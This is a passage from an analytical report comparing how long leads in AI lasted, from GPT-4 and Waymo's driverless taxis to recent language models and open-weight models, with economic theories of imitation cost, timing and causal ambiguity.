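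Secrecy could still have delayed OpenAI's competitors. If OpenAI had published GPT-4's full method in March 2023, a prepared company such as Google might have matched the model in months, as Facebook did with AlphaGo Zero. We can't estimate the effect of secrecy, because there was no competitor with the full method to compare with the others.

### Why the record can't separate the explanations

OpenAI increased its compute and changed its methods at the same time for GPT-4, and it never published tests of how much each contributed. DeepMind tested AlphaFold 2 part by part, but nobody outside OpenAI can do this with GPT-4. Even the estimate of GPT-4's compute comes from outsiders.

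Engineering experience and undisclosed methods also overlap. A rule for choosing the learning rate of a very large model might be an unpublished method if someone at OpenAI had written it down, and tacit knowledge if the engineers just knew it. Either way, a rival without the rule would see its training run go wrong for no obvious reason.

Anthropic had experienced people but much less money than OpenAI, so a shortage of compute is a plausible reason for its delay. Google had money, chips and experience, so its delay is more likely to reflect a late start, missing methods or both. The date when Google decided to train a model as large as GPT-4 would best help distinguish these explanations, but it is not known. If Google decided only after seeing OpenAI's success, its delay may have been little more than the time needed to build the model. If it decided in early 2022 and still took until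 December 2023, it probably didn't know something that OpenAI did.

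## Data and operating experience: driverless taxis

AI systems need some things that build up only through use. A driverless-taxi company needs records of rare situations on the road, staff who have dealt with them and a safety record that regulators trust. A rival can't buy these ready-made, so it may stay behind for years even if it has plenty of money and knows how the leader's system works. The best test of this is Waymo, a sister company of Google, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in October 2020. General Motors (GM), Baidu, Amazon and Tesla all funded competitors, so Waymo's lead was clearly contested.

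### Why building faster costs more

*Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* (Dierickx and Cool, 1989) compares a company's know-how to the water in a bathtub. Research spending is the tap, and know-how that goes out of date is the leak. A company can increase its research spending at any moment, but its know-how still takes time to build up.

Investing at a faster rate also wastes money. Dierickx and Cool call this "time compression diseconomies" and give the example of business students, who learn less in a one-year course than in a two-year course even if everything except time is doubled.

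Suppose that the know-how a company gains in a year is the square root of its spending in billions of dollars. A leader that spends $1 billion a year for eight years gains eight units for $8 billion. A follower that spends $2 billion a year for four years pays the same total but gains only 4 × √2, or about 5.7 units. To gain all eight units in less time, it must pay more:

| Years taken to gain eight units | Spending per year | Total cost |
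|---|---|---|
| 8 | $1 billion | $8 billion |
| 4 | $4 billion | $16 billion |
| 2 | $16 billion | $32 billion |
| 1 | $64 billion | $64 billion |

Each halving of the time doubles the total cost. The square root is only an illustration, and the actual increase in cost could be much smaller or larger.

Other effects can lengthen or shorten the lead. A company that already knows a lot may find it easier to learn more. But if a fifth of all know-how goes out of date each year, and the leader and its rival add the same amount, the gap between them shrinks by a fifth each year. A rival may also find a substitute for what the leader has. Xerox had a large service network for its copiers, for example, and Canon competed by designing copiers that needed less service.

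### Waymo's progress

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. In 2015 it gave a blind man, Steve Mahan, a ride in Austin with nobody in the driver's seat. By November 2017, some of its minivans were driving around a Phoenix suburb with the driver's seat empty, though an employee still rode in the back, according to The Hustle's *Waymo wins the self-driving car race… kinda*. Waymo (2017) reported that it had already driven 3.5 million miles in self-driving mode on public roads.

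A few hundred Waymo customers began taking rides without a safety driver in the summer of 2019, but they had to sign non-disclosure agreements (Bloomberg, *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona*, 2020). Waymo opened the driverless service to the public on 8 October 2020 (Waymo, 2020).

Waymo's driverless mileage grew slowly at first. Waymo (2023) announced its first million miles without a driver more than two years after the public launch. The total had passed 127 million by September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). Waymo says it had passed 270 million by the end of June 2026. Waymo therefore drove more than half of the distance in the last nine months.

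By September 2026 the service covered 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Bloomberg estimated that it had more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area and more than 500 in Phoenix, but only a little over 50 in Houston (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*). In late October, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage across five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

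Waymo calculates that its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had, and 95 percent fewer causing serious injury. The company produced these figures itself, but Quartz (2026) notes that the research was peer-reviewed and that Waymo reports crashes to federal authorities. Quartz also notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped, so the figures may not hold elsewhere.

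### What counts as a match

A rival matches Waymo here if it carries paying members of the public with no employee in the car, covers a comparable area and has a comparable safety record. It may still have people help its cars remotely, as Waymo does. In California, Waymo's remote staff helped its cars about four times per 100 rides in the third quarter of 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

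| Company | First public rides with no employee in the car | Time after Waymo's public launch | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise (GM) | February 2022; permit to charge fares in June 2022 | 16 months; 20 months with fares | Closed |
| Apollo Go (Baidu) | August 2022, with fares | 22 months | Operating or testing in 30 cities |
| Zoox (Amazon) | September 2025, free at first | 59 months | Much smaller than Waymo |
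| Tesla | Around the start of 2026 | About 63 months | Seven cities |

Cruise was the first to meet the first two conditions. Its permit allowed 30 cars on certain San Francisco streets, only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour and in reasonable weather, according to the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). Cruise later expanded to Austin, Houston and Phoenix (Wessling 2024, *GM will no longer fund Cruise's robotaxi development*), so by 2023 it may have covered an area comparable to Waymo's original one.

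That October, a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later. The department's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists among its reasons that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise therefore did not meet the safety condition. GM stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

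Baidu started with five cars each in the Chinese cities of Wuhan and Chongqing, running only in the daytime (Bloomberg's *Baidu Wins Approval for China's First Full Driverless Taxis*). This was too small to match Waymo's Phoenix service, but Baidu's service, Apollo Go, has since grown much larger. A Chinese report on Baidu's results, *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), gives a total of over 390 million kilometres (about 240 million miles) by the end of October 2026. That is close to Waymo's total in June, but Baidu's figure may include driving with an employee in the car. Apollo Go covered about 21 million miles in the third quarter, while Waymo was adding about 50 million a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026).

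eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that Zoox launched in Las Vegas with a vehicle it had designed as a taxi. There is no good evidence that Zoox has matched Waymo's service area or safety record.

Tesla had removed the human monitors from some of its Austin taxis by about the start of 2026, judging from HNGN's *Tesla Expands Service of Unsupervised Robotaxis To Entire Austria [sic] Metro Area* (2026). In August, Bonk was still unsure whether the whole Austin fleet was running without them (*Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, 2026). In November, Fort Worth became the seventh city where Tesla's service had no monitor in the car, according to *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

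Tesla announced in September 2026 that it had passed one million miles without supervision (James 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). This is too little driving to establish a safety record. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles on the roads it uses. A driver with that crash rate would have at most one injury crash in about 11 percent of million-mile stretches, so even a very good result could be luck.

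Waymo could not have met the safety condition in 2020 either, because it had driven too few miles, so it is fairer to time two leads. Waymo's lead with the Phoenix service as it was at launch lasted at least 20 months and probably ended when Baidu's service grew to a similar size, sometime after August 2022. The second lead is in Waymo's present combination of scale and published safety results, which no competitor had matched by late 2026.

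### Ideas, data and maps

Rivals had the main ideas. University teams built self-driving cars for races run by the US defence research agency DARPA between 2004 and 2007 and published much of what they had learned. Google hired people from those teams, and some of them later left to compete with it. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's project, co-founded Aurora. Anthony Levandowski started a company that Uber bought, and Waymo sued Uber over trade secrets and settled in 2018. Waymo's *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations* (2020) described its safety methods in the same month that it opened to the public. The case fits the view that several groups soon reach the same idea, and the long delay came from turning it into a reliable service.

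A shortage of driving data explains less of that delay than it might seem to. Most of Waymo's driverless miles came years after its lead began, so they can't have caused the lead. Tesla could collect data from the cars it sold, which drove far more miles than Waymo's fleet, yet it started its driverless service more than five years after Waymo did.

Experience running cars without a driver may matter more than total miles. When a person is ready to take over, a company learns less about how the car would cope alone, or how to rescue it if it got stuck. Waymo became faster at opening new cities. Near Phoenix, it took almost three years to go from removing the driver to opening a public service. In Denver, San Diego and Tampa, it was still preparing to remove the drivers on 8 July 2026 and was carrying the public by early September. Some of the improvement probably came from better cars and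 regulators more familiar with the technology, but it is what we would expect if experience makes further progress easier.

Maps and sensors are less of a barrier to a rival with money. When Waymo planned its service in Munich, it had to start by mapping the streets and testing with specialist drivers, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). Its maps of Phoenix are no use there, and a competitor could do the same work. That work slows everyone's expansion but doesn't explain why Waymo is ahead.

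Safety engineering is a more plausible barrier. By 2017 Waymo's cars had backup systems for steering, braking, computing and power, and the company had run more than 20,000 different tests on a private track. A rival can copy the list of backups from a published report but needs time to find out whether they work together in rare emergencies.

### Permits, money and accidents

Regulators did not consistently favour Waymo. In February 2022, the CPUC gave Waymo and Cruise the same permit on the same day, allowing them to charge for rides with a safety driver (CPUC, 2022). Cruise was then the first company allowed to charge for driverless rides in California. China's rules required someone in the car until Baidu received its permits, so regulation rather than technical problems may explain part of Baidu's 22-month delay.

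Developing driverless taxis required money, but money was not enough. GM bought control of Cruise in 2016 and lost more than $10 billion on it, according to KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis*. Ford closed its own venture, Argo AI, in 2022 because it saw no path to profit for several years. Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, kept funding it. If experience takes years to build, an investor who gives up halfway loses most of the benefit, so Waymo's advantage came partly from having a more patient owner.

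Hurrying may have hurt Cruise. It received a permit for paid driverless rides about six years after GM bought it, while Waymo took more than eleven years from its first work to launch a public service. However, Cruise already had work to build on when GM bought it in 2016, and it could use research that hadn't existed when Waymo began in 2009. One accident, which Cruise failed to disclose fully, is also weak evidence that the whole programme had moved too fast.

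The accident lengthened Waymo's lead. Cruise had been competing with Waymo in San Francisco and had started less than two years behind. If Cruise had kept its permits and funding, Waymo might now have an American rival of similar size. Some of the present gap therefore reflects Cruise's failure rather than the time a competent company needs to catch up.

### Whether learned driving has shortened the catch-up

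In end-to-end driving, a neural network learns from examples to turn camera images directly into steering, braking and acceleration. The older approach uses separate programs to identify objects, predict how they will move and plan a route between them. If the newer approach works well enough without detailed maps or years of engineering for special cases, it could make part of Waymo's accumulated work unnecessary, much as Canon's copiers reduced the value of Xerox's service network.

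Tesla is the main test because its taxis rely on cameras and end-to-end networks. It reached a million unsupervised miles in about eight months, while Waymo took more than three years from its first rides without a safety driver in 2019. Tesla's total was 380,000 miles in late July 2026 and had more than doubled by early September.

The comparison favours Tesla because it builds its own cars in large numbers and launched after Waymo had made regulators and passengers more used to driverless taxis. Tesla had also been developing automated driving for about a decade before it removed the monitors, so its total catch-up time was not short. End-to-end learning may have helped it expand after launch, but there is no good evidence yet that it has shortened the time needed to match Waymo, which drives 50 million miles a quarter.

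## Advances that rivals matched within weeks or months

Rivals matched several well-known AI advances within weeks or months, whereas Waymo's competitors have needed years to catch up. Each of the six cases below has firm dates and a test for comparing the leader with its rival. Such short leads are normal among recent language models, which have held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for a median of about seven weeks.

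| Advance | First match | Time | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 (OpenAI), 6 April 2022 | Imagen (Google), 23 May 2022 | 47 days | A common test of generated images |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic), 20 June 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta), 23 July 2024 | 33 days | ECI, within the margin of error |
| o1-preview (OpenAI), 12 September 2024 | R1 (DeepSeek), 20 January 2025 | 130 days | Score thresholds on several benchmarks |
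| Gold-medal score in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (OpenAI), 19 July 2025 | Google DeepMind, 21 July 2025 | 2 days | Points in the contest |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic), 7 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI), 23 April 2026 | 16 days | British government cyber tests, though a newer version of Mythos Preview did better |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), 9 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI), by 17 November 2026 | 8 days at most | ECI, roughly tied |

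### How to tell copying from parallel work

A rival can catch up quickly by learning from the leader. The leader's announcement shows what is possible, and sometimes how to do it. If the public can use the leader's system, the rival can also study its answers or train its own model on them (distillation). *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes copying as the usual pattern among language-model developers, in which one laboratory jumps ahead and the others work out what it did and rebuild it in their own models.

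A rival that matched an advance within weeks or months may have copied it, or may already have been building a similar system. Copying is evidence that announcements speed rivals up, because a copier would have taken longer if the leader had kept quiet. A rival doing parallel work would have finished at about the same time without the announcement, which is evidence that several groups reach the same idea independently.

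Release dates alone can't tell us whether a rival drew on the leader's work or developed the advance independently. We also need to know when the rival started work, when it finished training, and when it could first read about the leader's method or use the leader's system.

- If the rival finished training before the announcement, it can't have learned how to build its system from it.
- If it started before the announcement and finished afterwards, it could have changed only the later stages of its work.
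- If it started afterwards, it at least knew that the attempt could succeed.

Companies seldom publish the dates when they finished training their models, but a short interval between rival releases can indicate whether training was already complete, because large models take months to train and test. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that if Anthropic finished training the model underlying Claude Fable 5 in mid-February 2026, it took 114 days to release it in June. A company that releases a rival model two weeks after an announcement had almost certainly finished its main training run before the announcement, though it may have hurried the release or made late adjustments in response.

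### Images and mathematics

DALL-E 2 makes images from written descriptions. In 2022, researchers usually tested such programs by having them make images from the captions of ordinary photographs, then using a neural network to measure how much the images as a group differed from real photographs. Lower scores are better. OpenAI's previous program, GLIDE, scored 12.24, and DALL-E 2 scored 10.39. Google reported a score of 7.27 for Imagen, a larger improvement over DALL-E 2 than DALL-E 2 had made over GLIDE.

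Google also reported that people preferred Imagen's pictures for a set of 200 descriptions. Google had written the descriptions itself, so the result on the common test is better evidence of a match.

Google announced Imagen 47 days after OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. Google can hardly have designed, trained, tested and written up Imagen in that time, so it must have done most of the work before OpenAI's announcement. Even if DALL-E 2 came too late to help, Google could have learned from GLIDE, which OpenAI had published in December 2021. All three programs used diffusion, in which a network starts with random noise and removes it step by step until an image appears.

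Google did not let the public use Imagen. People who wanted an alternative to DALL-E 2 had to wait for Midjourney, which opened to the public on 12 July, or Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download from 22 August, four and a half months after OpenAI's announcement. There is less evidence on whether either program matched DALL-E 2's quality at the time. Stable Diffusion's main method came from a paper that researchers in Munich and their colleagues had posted in December 2021, before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, so it was not a copy.

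In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a model attempt the six problems set at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, under the students' time limits. Both models solved five problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. OpenAI announced its result on 19 July, after three former medallists had marked the answers. Google DeepMind announced its result two days later, with marks from the contest's officials.

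Google DeepMind announced a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad two days after OpenAI did. It had clearly been working towards this result for some time, since nobody could build such a model in two days and it had come within a point of gold the year before. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said the company had held back its announcement because the organisers had asked AI companies to wait. The two-day lead therefore comes from when the companies chose to announce their results. The matching medals don't show that the models were equally good, however, because a contest with six problems is a coarse measure, and one model might have done much better on a larger set of hard problems.

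### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Anthropic let only selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview because it judged the model's cyber capabilities too dangerous for a general release. Sixteen days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found the two about equally capable. GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4 percent of the time on AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6 percent, a difference within the margin of error, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, succeeded 52.4 percent of the time. In a longer simulated attack, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three.

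Sixteen days is too short for OpenAI to have built GPT-5.5 in response to Mythos Preview, and restricted access to that model would also have made it difficult to train on its answers. AISI regards these abilities as a by-product of general improvements in reasoning, programming and working independently. If so, OpenAI could have reached the same level by continuing to improve its models, without knowing what Anthropic had done.

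AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which did better. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it completed the same simulation in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts. With only ten attempts each, two equally good models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. But the newer version did better in both simulations, so it was probably the stronger model.

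Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one scale. It finds that the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to its partners in April was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. People who saw no difference between the models had often relied on scores for an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or on tests where both models scored close to the maximum.

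Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend when it was announced on 7 April, so the trend would have reached its level in early November. GPT-5.5 was three months ahead on 23 April, so the trend would have reached its level in late July. Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 was therefore about three and a half months of ordinary progress, rather than seven. This estimate is uncertain because the 90 percent ranges for the models' leads over the trend are 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5.

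GPT-5.5 therefore matched an early version of Mythos Preview within weeks, but probably not the version that Anthropic's partners used. OpenAI had passed that version by 23 October, when Mantell and Stewart gave cyber scores of 165 to Mythos Preview, 162 to GPT-5.5 and 171 to OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra. Measured by the partners' version, Anthropic's lead lasted at most six and a half months.

### Release schedules

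Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI, five points above the previous record, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026). By Epoch AI's calculation, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points is about four months of progress at that rate. OpenAI roughly closed the gap within eight days. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) calls them the two models at the top of the index.

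OpenAI must have had GPT-6.2 Astra nearly ready when Anthropic released Fable 5.2, since it did not make four months of progress in the eight days that followed. If OpenAI had released its model two weeks earlier, Anthropic would have been the one catching up.

Other tests give mixed results on whether GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks it second to Fable 5.2 overall but first on a test of scientific research work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that it came first on a set of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, but also calls it bad at software engineering. The two companies were clearly close, but Astra would not count as a match under a standard that required one on every test.

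The evidence of parallel work is better for Llama 3.1 405B. In April 2024, two months before Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Meta said it was still training its largest Llama model. The finished model scored 129 on the ECI and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130. Epoch AI rated the two on par. Anthropic's release might have influenced Meta's final adjustments, but Meta had decided to train the model, and paid for much of the computing, before it could have seen Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

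### DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's o1-preview was one of the first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. DeepSeek's R1, another reasoning model, passed several of the same benchmark thresholds 4.3 months after o1-preview. R1 also scored higher on the ECI, with 139.7 to o1-preview's 135.8.

The lag is very different by two other standards. An October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 134.3 on the ECI, 1.5 points below o1-preview and well within the margin of error, although it was not a reasoning model. Anthropic had therefore nearly caught up on general ability in 40 days. Cloutier and colleagues used a small set of tests suited to reasoning models and found that R1 fell short. By their measure, an updated R1 closed the gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview.

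OpenAI had also replaced the model that R1 matched by the time R1 appeared, so DeepSeek was still behind, although R1 is often said to have brought it level with OpenAI. OpenAI released the full o1 in December 2024, which scored 142.7 on the ECI, three points above R1. The first open-weight model to score higher than o1 was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 in July 2025, seven months after o1's release.

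It is hard to say how much DeepSeek learned from OpenAI. In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, DeepSeek published the reinforcement-learning algorithm it later used to train R1. Cloutier and colleagues report that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on letting models do more computing before they answer. DeepSeek previewed its reasoning model on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview, so it must either have been working on one already or have been very well prepared to respond.

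But o1-preview could still have helped DeepSeek. OpenAI's announcement included charts showing that the model improved steadily with more reinforcement learning and more time to think, which would have given DeepSeek reason to invest heavily in the approach. OpenAI showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, so copying the model from its answers would have been difficult. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later denied doing so deliberately but acknowledged that text from the web could have included such outputs.

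The most useful missing date is when DeepSeek began the large-scale training that led to R1. OpenAI's announcement on 12 September 2024 may have saved DeepSeek months of uncertainty if that training began afterwards, but at most encouraged it to continue if the training was already under way. Judging by the available dates, DeepSeek probably developed the technique independently and was influenced by OpenAI in deciding to pursue it on a large scale.

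### The lag of open-weight models

R1 is part of a wider pattern in which developers of open-weight models follow the companies that keep their weights private. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models overall by an average of three months since January 2023. In May 2026, it put the average for that year at four months.

Both estimates use a lenient definition of catching up. The ECI can't rank similar models with confidence, so Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up if its score is not significantly lower than the leader's. For the May estimate, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times with random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the leader in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If Epoch AI had required a strictly higher score, the lag would have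 been six months.

Six months is probably closer to what people usually mean by catching up. The average gap in early 2026 was 8 points, which would take about seven months to close at the long-run rate of 14 points a year. The lenient rule is sensible for deciding whether two particular models differ, but it shortens the average lag because it counts every doubtful case as a match.

The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind. The 90 percent range for the first estimate was 1.1 to 5.3 months, and Epoch AI calculated the two averages differently. For the October estimate, it compared when open and closed models reached each score. For the May estimate, it measured the age, on each day, of the closed models that the best open model had caught up with. The lag also varies a lot. It almost vanished after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, then grew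 again when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. By the count in *How far behind are open models?*, it was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

Cloutier and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They divide language models into three generations and find that open models took about half as long in each generation as in the one before to match the first leading closed model. Open models took 8.5 months for reasoning models and 4.8 months for Claude Opus 4.5, which Cloutier and colleagues treat as the start of the current generation, AI agents. But GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and open models took six months to match it. A trend with only three points shouldn't depend so much on the choice of one model.

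All these figures probably make open models look closer to closed models than they are, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the figures leave out unreleased closed models. Moonshot's open model Kimi K3, released 37 days after Claude Fable 5, scored higher than Fable on Cloutier and colleagues' tests, but it was five points behind on the ECI, and the writers still preferred Fable for their daily work. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work. The open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, where the leading closed models did best.

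## What separates lasting leads from short ones

The table below orders the leads by length and ends with two systems that have no known match. A range means the date of the match depends on how much proof we require. "Access" means people could use the system through the developer's service but could not download it.

| Advance | Length of lead | Method published? | Cost to match | Rivals already at work? | Reason to try | Trained system released? |
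|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 5.5–9.5 years | Chip design, two years later | Custom chips or better software | Mostly on PC programs | Weak, except for PC software | No |
| AlphaStar, October 2019 | About 4 years, for part of the game | Yes | A fraction of DeepMind's computing | A few | Weak | No |
| DeepNash, 2022 | 32–35 months | Yes | A few thousand dollars | Few known | Weak | No |
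| Waymo's original service, 2020 | At least 20 months | In part | Billions of dollars | Yes | Strong | No |
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | 19 months | In full after 7.5 months | About $100,000, plus data preparation | Yes | Strong until the release | After 7.5 months |
| AlphaGo Lee, 2016 | 12–25 months | Yes | Over 1,450 GPU-days | Yes | Mainly prestige | No |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 12 months | No | About 10²⁵ operations | Yes | Strong | Access |
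| GPT-3, 2020 | 7 months | Yes | Millions of dollars | Able but not trying | Strong once announced | Access |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | 6–16 months | Yes | At least 18,000 GPU-days | Yes | Mainly prestige | No |
| AlphaFold 3, 2024 | 4–21 months | Yes | Not known | Yes | Strong | To academics, after 6 months |
| o1-preview, 2024 | 4 months | No | Not known | Probably | Strong | Access |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | 16 days to 6.5 months | No | Not known | Yes | Strong | Access for selected organisations |
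| DALL-E 2, 2022 | 47 days | Yes | Not known | Yes | Strong | Access |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | 33 days | No | 4 × 10²⁵ operations | Yes | Strong | Access |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 2026 | 8 days at most | No | Not known | Yes | Strong | Access |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold, 2025 | 2 days | No | Not known | Yes | Mainly prestige | No |
| Pluribus, 2019 | No published match | In outline | $144 of computing, plus software | Unclear | Strong, but also a reason for silence | No |
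| OpenAI Five, 2019 | No known match | Yes | At least 150 petaflop/s-days | None known | Weak | No |

In every case where the lead clearly ended within two months, rivals were already working on the same problem. But rivals were also already working on driverless taxis, protein structures and large language models, where some leads lasted a year or more, so an early start did not guarantee that they would catch up quickly. Publishing the method did not guarantee it either. DeepMind published most of its game-playing methods and kept its leads for months or years, while OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed little about their recent models and lost leads within weeks.

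Economists and sociologists have proposed several explanations for slow imitation in other fields, and the AI cases in this report allow a rough test of each.

### The cost of copying

Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner measured the cost of imitation in 1981. According to Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, they collected figures on 48 new products from American chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies. They counted every cost of bringing a copy to market, from research to the start of manufacturing and sales. Imitators had already copied 34 of the products, and the researchers used the innovators' estimates for the other 14.

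On average, imitation cost about 65 percent as much as the original innovation and took about 70 percent as long. But for about half the products, imitation cost either less than 40 percent or more than 90 percent as much as the original. About one product in seven was no cheaper to copy than to invent, often because the innovator had specialised experience that it had not disclosed in its patents. Patents gave weak protection. Rivals imitated 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years, and a patent typically raised the cost of imitation by 11 percent.

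Copying GPT-3 cost much less, relative to the original, than Mansfield's average. Meta spent 12 percent as much on computing for its replication as OpenAI had spent on the original, according to Rethink Priorities' central estimates. The estimates are uncertain, but even the highest plausible figure for Meta ($10 million) is two-thirds of the lowest for OpenAI ($15 million). Meta benefited from newer chips and free software, and it didn't have to build a factory.

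Cost seems to determine which groups can match an advance more than how soon one of them does. It did slow some of AlphaGo Zero's rivals. The volunteers behind Leela Zero started within a week of DeepMind's paper, but Facebook overtook them with far more GPUs. However, matching DeepNash at Stratego took almost three years, even though it required only a few thousand dollars of computing. Meta matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 33 days, with a training run that used almost twice as much compute as GPT-4's.

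### When rivals start

Mansfield timed imitation from the start of the imitator's own work, whereas a lead runs from the leader's announcement. If the leader took *T* months to develop a system, an imitator needs a fraction *r* of that time, and it started *s* months before the announcement, then

lead = *rT* − *s*

Suppose a model took 12 months to develop and *r* is Mansfield's average of 0.7. A rival that starts on the day of the announcement needs 8.4 months to match it. A rival that started eight months earlier needs only 12 more days. Both are equally good at building models, so the difference between the leads comes entirely from their starting dates. In practice, *r* would be higher for the early starter, because it would have had nothing to copy until the announcement.

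The same ratio gives plausible figures for some long leads. Deep Blue took twelve years to develop, so by this ratio a rival starting from nothing in 1997 would have needed 8.4 years, which is within the range for the actual lead. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the PC programs that caught up were not copying IBM's machine. Waymo took more than eleven years to launch its service, so a company that started from nothing on the launch date would match it around the end of 2028.

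DALL-E 2 fits this explanation well. Google must have done most of the work on Imagen before OpenAI's announcement, and finished it only 47 days afterward. GPT-3 also fits. Google and DeepMind had the people and machines but no comparable project under way, and DeepMind needed seven months to match it.

None of AlphaFold 2's rivals matched it in the seven and a half months before DeepMind published the method, even though they had worked on protein structure for years. Earlier work helps rivals catch up quickly only if it has produced something close to the right design.

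### Not knowing why it worked

A rival may see that a product is better without knowing which of the leader's choices made it so. Economists call this causal ambiguity. Lippman and Rumelt (1982), in *Uncertain Imitability*, modelled it by assuming that nobody can tell in advance how efficient a new company will turn out to be. A summary that Klein (2012) quotes in *Why Do Firms Differ?* describes how the model works:

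1. Each company pays a fixed cost to enter the industry.
2. It then draws its production costs at random from a known distribution.
3. Companies with bad draws leave, and those with good draws stay and make unusually high profits.

For example, suppose entry costs $10 million and gives each company a one-in-five chance of earning $50 million and otherwise nothing. The average entrant breaks even, so outsiders have no reason to join. Each successful company is still $40 million ahead, and rivals can't copy it because its success was partly luck.

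In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much of each model's score on one broad test came from its training compute, release date and developer, and treated the remainder as particular to that model. Among ten major developers, models whose remainders were near the top of the range used compute 41 times as efficiently as those near the bottom.

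Some of that spread is deliberate, since developers tune certain models for particular tasks. But the spread remains after accounting for which company made each model, which suggests that even a good developer only partly controls how well a given model turns out. A rival that hired the leader's whole team might still, by chance, produce a worse model.

The explanation that secrecy prolongs a lead fits GPT-4 but not o1-preview. OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4's method, and rivals needed a year to match the model. OpenAI also kept o1-preview's method secret and hid most of the model's reasoning, but DeepSeek matched it on several tests in 130 days.

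A later theoretical paper, *Causal Ambiguity, Complexity, and Capability-Based Advantage*, modelled a challenger that learns by watching the leader. It found that ambiguity about causes was necessary for a lasting advantage in know-how, but not sufficient. The o1-preview case is consistent with ambiguity not being sufficient. AlphaGo Zero's lead is consistent with ambiguity being necessary, even though DeepMind published both the method and tests of its main parts, because its rivals mostly lacked compute rather than know-how.

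### Choices that depend on each other

A rival that can see everything the leader does may still fail to copy all of it correctly. Porter (1996), in *What is Strategy*, calculates that a competitor with a 90 percent chance of matching any one of a company's activities has an 81 percent chance of matching two and a 66 percent chance of matching four. By the same arithmetic, its chance of matching 20 is 12 percent.

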